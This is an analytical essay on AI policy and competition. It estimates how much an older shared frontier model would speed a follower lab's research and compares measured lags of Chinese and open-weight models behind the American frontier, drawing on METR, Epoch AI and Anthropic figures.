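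In September, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the share was 26 percent in August. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

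"Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude rated its own role, and the ratings don't measure time saved. If people now spend their days supervising, a task that Claude leads may not get done much sooner.

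### Where the assistants still fail

Models contribute much less when they have to come up with the research themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it could soon.

Anthropic had described the same weakness in April, when it released details of Mythos Preview. As Kwa reports, the company wrote that the acceleration came mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, and that it fell well short of doubling the pace of progress.

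This weakness may matter less to the recipient than to the leader. The leader needs new ideas, while the recipient can often rebuild methods that others have published, which is mostly engineering. An assistant could therefore help with more of the recipient's work. Suppose the leader's new assistant makes 60% of the leader's work five times faster, and the older assistant makes 80% of the recipient's work three times faster. The leader's researchers would then be 1.9 times as fast as before, and the recipient's 2.1 times as fast. But this advantage shrinks as the recipient runs out of published methods to rebuild.

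Followers also have their own assistants. MiniMax says its model M2.7 assisted in its own training, but this is the company's own account and doesn't establish how much time the model saved. If a recipient's own model can already do this kind of work, a shared model speeds up its research only if it is better than that model.

### The value of an assistant six or twelve months old

Several measures give an idea of how much worse an older assistant is.

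| Measure | Earlier | Later | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times (fourth quarter of 2025) | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | 6 |
| Length of task a model completes half the time | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 6 |
| Success on Anthropic's hardest coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | 6 |
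| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | 6 |
| How much faster the model makes a piece of training code | about 3 times (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | about 52 times (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 11 |

Kwa gives the figures for merged code, and Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's results on coding tasks and training code. The task lengths come from METR and refer to the time a human expert needs, not how long the model works (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are neater than real research. The measurements are also imprecise: for Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

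*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, found that the tasks AI models could handle had been getting about ten times longer each year. At that rate, a six-month-old assistant could handle tasks about a third as long as the newest one could, and a twelve-month-old assistant could handle tasks a tenth as long.

None of these figures is itself a research speed-up, but Kwa's method and Greenblatt's formula can turn the code figures into one.

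| Quarter | Code output | Researchers' speed-up | Research speed-up with the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

By this estimate, a three-month-old assistant provides about four-fifths of the additional speed that the newest one does, and a six-month-old assistant provides about two-fifths. The series doesn't go back a full year, but METR's trial suggests that assistants from early 2025 may have given experienced developers no benefit. A recipient that got a twelve-month-old assistant in mid-2026 would probably have gained very little research speed from it.

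Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's trial is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code that does the same job. If so, the research speed-ups for the first and last rows fall to about 1.1 and 1.5, and a six-month delay would remove about four-fifths of the benefit.

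However, these comparisons probably overstate the disadvantage of using an older model, because Anthropic's staff also got better tools, learned to use agents and presumably ran more of them between late 2025 and mid-2026. A recipient that used the older model with newer scaffolding and working methods would get more out of it than Anthropic did when it was new. But the recipient would need to develop or copy those methods and have enough chips to run many agents.

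Unreleased models have the opposite effect. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026, while outsiders had to wait until at least April. A lag measured from release would therefore understate how far the recipient's assistant is behind the sharer's.

A year-old model will also be more useful as a research assistant in 2027 than a year-old model was in 2026. With a twelve-month lag, recipients would get a July 2026 model in July 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A sharer could therefore be handing over a model that was already a serious research assistant a year earlier. The sharer may struggle to judge how capable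 the model is, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### When a faster recipient still falls behind

A recipient that speeds up can still fall further behind, because the leader has a better assistant and may speed up more.

This example assumes a research speed-up of 1.8 for the leader and 1.3 for a recipient whose assistant is six months older than the leader's. It ignores growth in training compute and counts the leader's pace without AI as 1. The table shows how the capability gap changes over a year if the recipient relies on its own research. One unit is what the leader would achieve in a month without AI.

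| Situation | Leader's pace | Recipient's pace | Change in gap over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally fast without AI, and only the leader has an assistant | 1.8 | 1.0 | grows by 9.6 |
| Equally fast without AI, and both have assistants | 1.8 | 1.3 | grows by 6.0 |
| Recipient's pace without AI is 0.8, and both have assistants | 1.8 | 1.04 | grows by 9.1 |
| The same, but the leader halves its pace | 0.9 | 1.04 | shrinks by 1.7 |

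In the second row, the shared assistant saves the recipient 3.6 units a year, but the recipient still falls further behind. To gain on a leader moving at full speed, a recipient with an underlying pace of 0.8 would need an assistant that multiplied its research speed by more than 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, which is a bigger boost than the leader gets from its own newer assistant.

Engineering is a greater share of a follower's work, but that wouldn't be enough to make up the difference. In the earlier example, AI made the recipient's researchers 2.1 times as fast and the leader's 1.9 times as fast. With the same compute as before, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.5 for the recipient and 1.4 for the leader. The recipient would gain on the leader only if its pace without AI were at least 94% of the leader's. Few followers with much less compute are likely to meet that condition.

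The recipient would benefit if assistants stopped improving in ways that matter for research, perhaps because experiments became the bottleneck. An old assistant would then be nearly as useful as a new one. This seems unlikely to happen soon, since Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The recipient would also benefit if it increased its compute faster than the leader. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling research compute makes research 1.6 times as fast, which is more than the older assistant adds in this example.

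The recipient can't fall further behind than the fixed lag, because it can always switch to the newest shared model. But the assistant may help it improve that model. In the earlier example of a gain that runs out, the recipient recovered 1.8 months of a twelve-month lag. If an assistant made that work 1.3 times as fast and the frontier's pace stayed the same, the recipient would recover 2.4 months. If the frontier also became 1.8 times as fast, the recipient would recover only 0.6 months once the shared models came from the faster period. That is twice the 0.3 months it would recover without the assistant, but less than the 1.8 months it recovered before either side had AI to help with research.

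### If the leader slows down

The recipient has a better chance of catching up if the leader deliberately slows down. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would just change who leads. Sharing an older model makes this concern more serious, because the recipient can keep using it for research while the leader gives up the benefit of its better assistant.

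Suppose the leader slows from a pace of 1.8 to 0.9. A recipient with an underlying pace of 0.8 would still fall behind without an assistant. An assistant that speeds it up by a factor of 1.3 would raise its pace to 1.04, and it would start to catch up. A twelve-month lag at the leader's original pace is 12 × 1.8 = 21.6 units, so closing it would take about 154 months at those speeds.

The gap would probably close sooner, because the recipient's assistant would keep improving. For a year after the slow-down, the recipient would still receive models from the leader's fast period. If these models raised the recipient's research speed-up to 1.8, its pace would be 1.44, and the same gap would close in 40 months. If the recipient already had the weights of a good enough assistant, the sharer couldn't prevent this by lengthening the delay for later models.

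The transfers themselves also bring the recipient closer in capability. A twelve-month-old model is 21.6 units behind when the slow-down begins, but only 10.8 units behind a year after the leader halves its pace, even if the recipient has done no research. If the leader stops completely, the recipient gets the leader's best released model within twelve months under the schedule. The recipient's own research, at a pace of 1.04, would take almost 21 months to cover the same distance.

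A leader that planned to pause would therefore have to suspend the transfers too, or accept that the recipient would catch up. Even if it suspended them on the first day of the pause, the recipient would still have its older assistant. It would catch up in about 21 months instead of the 27 it would need without one, so the leader could pause for six fewer months before losing its lead. The leader could avoid losing that time only if the recipient also agreed to limit its research and the leader could verify that it was doing so.

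## The record of how far followers trail

The record so far suggests that access to older models isn't enough to reach the frontier. Since 2023, developers outside the leading American companies have been able to query year-old models through an API, and more recently they could download open-weight models that were only months behind the frontier. These developers have stayed fairly close, but Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

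### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the leading American model by seven months on average. For each day, it took the best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and counted back to the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

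In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, or 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Both figures are averages over January to May. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, however, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months rather than four.

The mismatch probably comes from a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months and 7 points, so open models haven't been catching up by this measure.

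Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured individual releases instead. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score and the day its weights came out. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
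|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 days |

These lags are measured on release day, when they are smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, simply because 29 days had passed since its release. If a follower releases a model every six months and each one starts two months behind, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases a model only once a year, the average rises to eight months, even though each new model still starts two months behind.

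*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six-month interval between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. In the same week in November, Ahmed estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That estimate is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's shorter measured lags.

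The US government has also estimated the lag. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, and an online discussion of the result is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant pointed out that a sceptic could read the evaluation as showing that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. Interconnects criticises CAISI for relying on its own private benchmark and on an unusual way of scoring ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

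However, the puzzle scores don't suggest that CAISI inflated the American models' results. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The official scores for the two American models were about six points higher than CAISI's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag, according to NDTV. The institute says the leading Chinese open-weight models perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

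### One model, one month behind or seven

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, shows how much the estimated lag depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the model's lag in several ways. The table also includes Raschka's figure, which is counted from the release of the weights.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
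| The same index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | more than 7 |

The Intelligence Index gave 58% of its weight to short programming tasks and work as an agent, both strengths of Chinese models. The ECI instead estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent. None of the 35 tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts.

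Other results outside ordinary programming show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open model, and one of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Artificial Analysis changed the Intelligence Index in late October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the new version may reveal a gap that the old tests had missed. But the model was the same, so its fall isn't evidence that Moonshot had slowed down.

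Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily obtain, with nine public ones. It measured the time between a closed model passing a certain score, such as 50% or 55%, and an open model passing the same score. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

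Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some private tests are also less private for American developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of its problems, which could make the best closed models look further ahead than they are.

Chinese developers don't seem to exaggerate their results more than American developers do. SPAR (2026) checked 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. The problem is more likely to be what developers train for than how they report their results.

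All these measurements leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got nothing similar until Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9. Counting from February instead of June would increase the lag of any follower that later matched Fable 5 by as much as three and a half months.

The best followers seem to trail the public frontier by about six months in general ability. Their lag is shorter on everyday programming and probably longer on difficult or unfamiliar work. It is less clear whether they are catching up. The British figures show the lag shrinking since 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the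 Intelligence Index before its revision, but never on the ECI.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from American models

Kimi K3 prompted several attempts to estimate how much a follower's progress depends on the leaders. Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher and writer, published a rough estimate of how much different factors contributed to Kimi K3. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, concludes that if Leech's estimate is roughly right, slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too.

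The breakdown deserves only limited weight. Leech made it immediately after the release, and according to the essay, it is unclear how confident Leech is in it. The essay also describes its argument as speculation without much empirical grounding, and suggests that someone start measuring how much of each foreign release depends on public American models.

Other judgements of K3 differ. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert writes that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and that Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. scaling01 says only that some of the ability of Chinese models must come from distillation. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and a larger model should do better even without outside help.

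Even with a reliable breakdown, we would not know how many months Moonshot saved. Suppose 30% of K3's improvement over its predecessor came from training on Claude's answers. Without them, Moonshot could have paid experts to write examples, used a weaker teacher or spent longer on reinforcement learning. It would have lost only the part of that 30% it couldn't replace in time.

### When access changed

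A better way to estimate the value of access is to look at what happened when followers gained or lost it. There are several such cases from the past two years, though none isolates the effect of access from other factors.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 but hid the model's full reasoning, which would have been the most useful part for a rival to copy. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. This suggests that a strong follower can reproduce a new method quickly without seeing the most useful outputs. But o1's answers were available, and knowing that the method worked would have saved DeepSeek a lot of searching.

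When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to selected partners. If followers advance mainly by querying the newest models, they should have been slow to match this one. In July, scaling01 put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and projected that Moonshot would reach that level in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement.

Moonshot may have been faster than that. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 when its weights came out on November 4, less than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fable 5's ECI score is 160, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. This comparison combines two indexes, and Raschka's is more favorable to Chinese models. The case is also a weak test of how followers do without access to Mythos, because scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from it. If so,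 followers could get some of Mythos's knowledge from Fable 5's outputs once Fable 5 was on sale.

In June, the American government put both models under export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. It also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. Fortune (2026) reports these restrictions in its coverage of Kimi K3. K3 was more than five points below Mythos Preview on the ECI, although Fortune describes it as a Mythos-level model that arrived months ahead of schedule.

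K3's arrival so soon after the restrictions doesn't prove that followers can do without access. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw its models on June 12 and restored them on July 1. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's training by then, and it could have used other American models while Anthropic's were unavailable.

Restrictions like these also distort the measured gap. When a leader holds back its best model, the public frontier stops rising, and any follower that releases a new model appears to catch up. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of K3's apparent success.

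The tightening against distillation has lasted longer, so it should eventually be more informative. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, The Business Times reports. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but on November 19 a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The same person said the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

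According to this account, the safeguards explain part of a roughly one-month delay, and the chip rule would explain any further delay. This is evidence that access matters, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns one model. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Z.ai's latest release, so it could easily have been late for ordinary engineering reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month with the shortest lag in Raschka's list, although Moonshot may have collected much of its data before the safeguards improved.

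If the lag is longer in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards, the chip rule or both caused it. The best test would compare a Chinese developer that lost access to American models but kept its chips with one that lost its chips but kept its access. However, developers are more likely to lose some of their access and some of their chips.

Another approach is to compare followers that use American models with followers that don't. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. An American company that broke those terms could expect a lawsuit, so Amazon presumably respects them. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet its open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

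We would expect this if distillation shortened a follower's lag by several months. But the two companies also differ in experience, research quality and how much they care about having the best open model. Google makes its own frontier models with enormous amounts of compute, yet in July it was behind the Chinese developers, including Moonshot, on the Intelligence Index. Amazon's longer lag can therefore be explained without distillation.

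### What a steady lag can show

Followers have mostly stayed four to ten months behind the frontier since 2024. This record fits two explanations equally well. Access to the leader's models may be all that keeps followers from falling further behind, in which case they would trail by the time it takes to collect outputs and train on them. Or followers may have started later and advanced at the same pace through their own work.

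The frontier began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024, but the lag in months did not grow. The followers must therefore have sped up by about as much as the leaders. Independent developers would be unlikely to do this by coincidence, so something probably links the two groups. The link could be access to models, published research such as methods for training reasoning models, or the growth in compute that both groups had.

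The two views imply different outcomes if followers lose access to American models. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and would advance at 80% of the frontier's pace without those models. Its lag would grow by 2.4 months in a year, to 9.4 months. At 95% of the frontier's pace, the lag would grow by only 0.6 months. Current measurements can't reliably detect a change that small, since they differ by several months for a single model.

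They also differ on what would happen if the leaders slowed down, the question tilmanr and Schaeffer raised. No leader has slowed down long enough to test this.

Year-old American models have been on sale throughout this period, and no follower has used them to reach the frontier. Followers that query American models mostly choose recent ones. If access to American models keeps the lag steady, it is mainly access to models much newer than a twelve-month schedule would provide.

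### A nominal lag longer than the follower's own

The best Chinese developers, then, are already much less than twelve months behind, so a twelve-month schedule would give them nothing better to run.

The table shows how much a transferred model would add on the day it arrived, before the recipient did any work on it.

| Recipient's own lag | Gain from a six-month-old model | Gain from a twelve-month-old model |
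|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026) | none | none |
| 6 months (open models on the ECI, strict rule) | none | none |
| 9 months (open models on private tests) | 3 months | none |
| 14 months (Chinese models in May 2024) | 8 months | 2 months |

When a recipient appears to trail the frontier by six months on public benchmarks, a six-month-old frontier model might still be several months better than the recipient's own on difficult tasks that the recipient hadn't trained for. A sharer that looked only at the benchmarks would think the model was harmless to transfer, since the recipient already seemed to have something as good.

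In every row, Chinese developers could still query current American models when they reached these levels, so none of the rows shows how far a follower working entirely alone would trail. An agreement that cut off this access would leave them further behind, but nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier example of a gain that runs out, a recipient that built on a twelve-month-old model ended up 10.2 months behind. For a developer now seven months behind, that model would be a useful starting point only if losing access set it back by more than about 3.2 months. For a recipient with weaker laboratories that is already ten months behind, a setback of just over 0.2 months would be enough.

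A sharer therefore needs to know how far the recipient trails before the transfers begin, and how that lag changes once the recipient loses access to current models. The sharer can measure that change by ending access some months before the first transfer. If access ends on the day of the first transfer, any later change in the lag could come from the shared model, the lost access or the recipient's own research, and test scores alone won't be enough to separate these causes.
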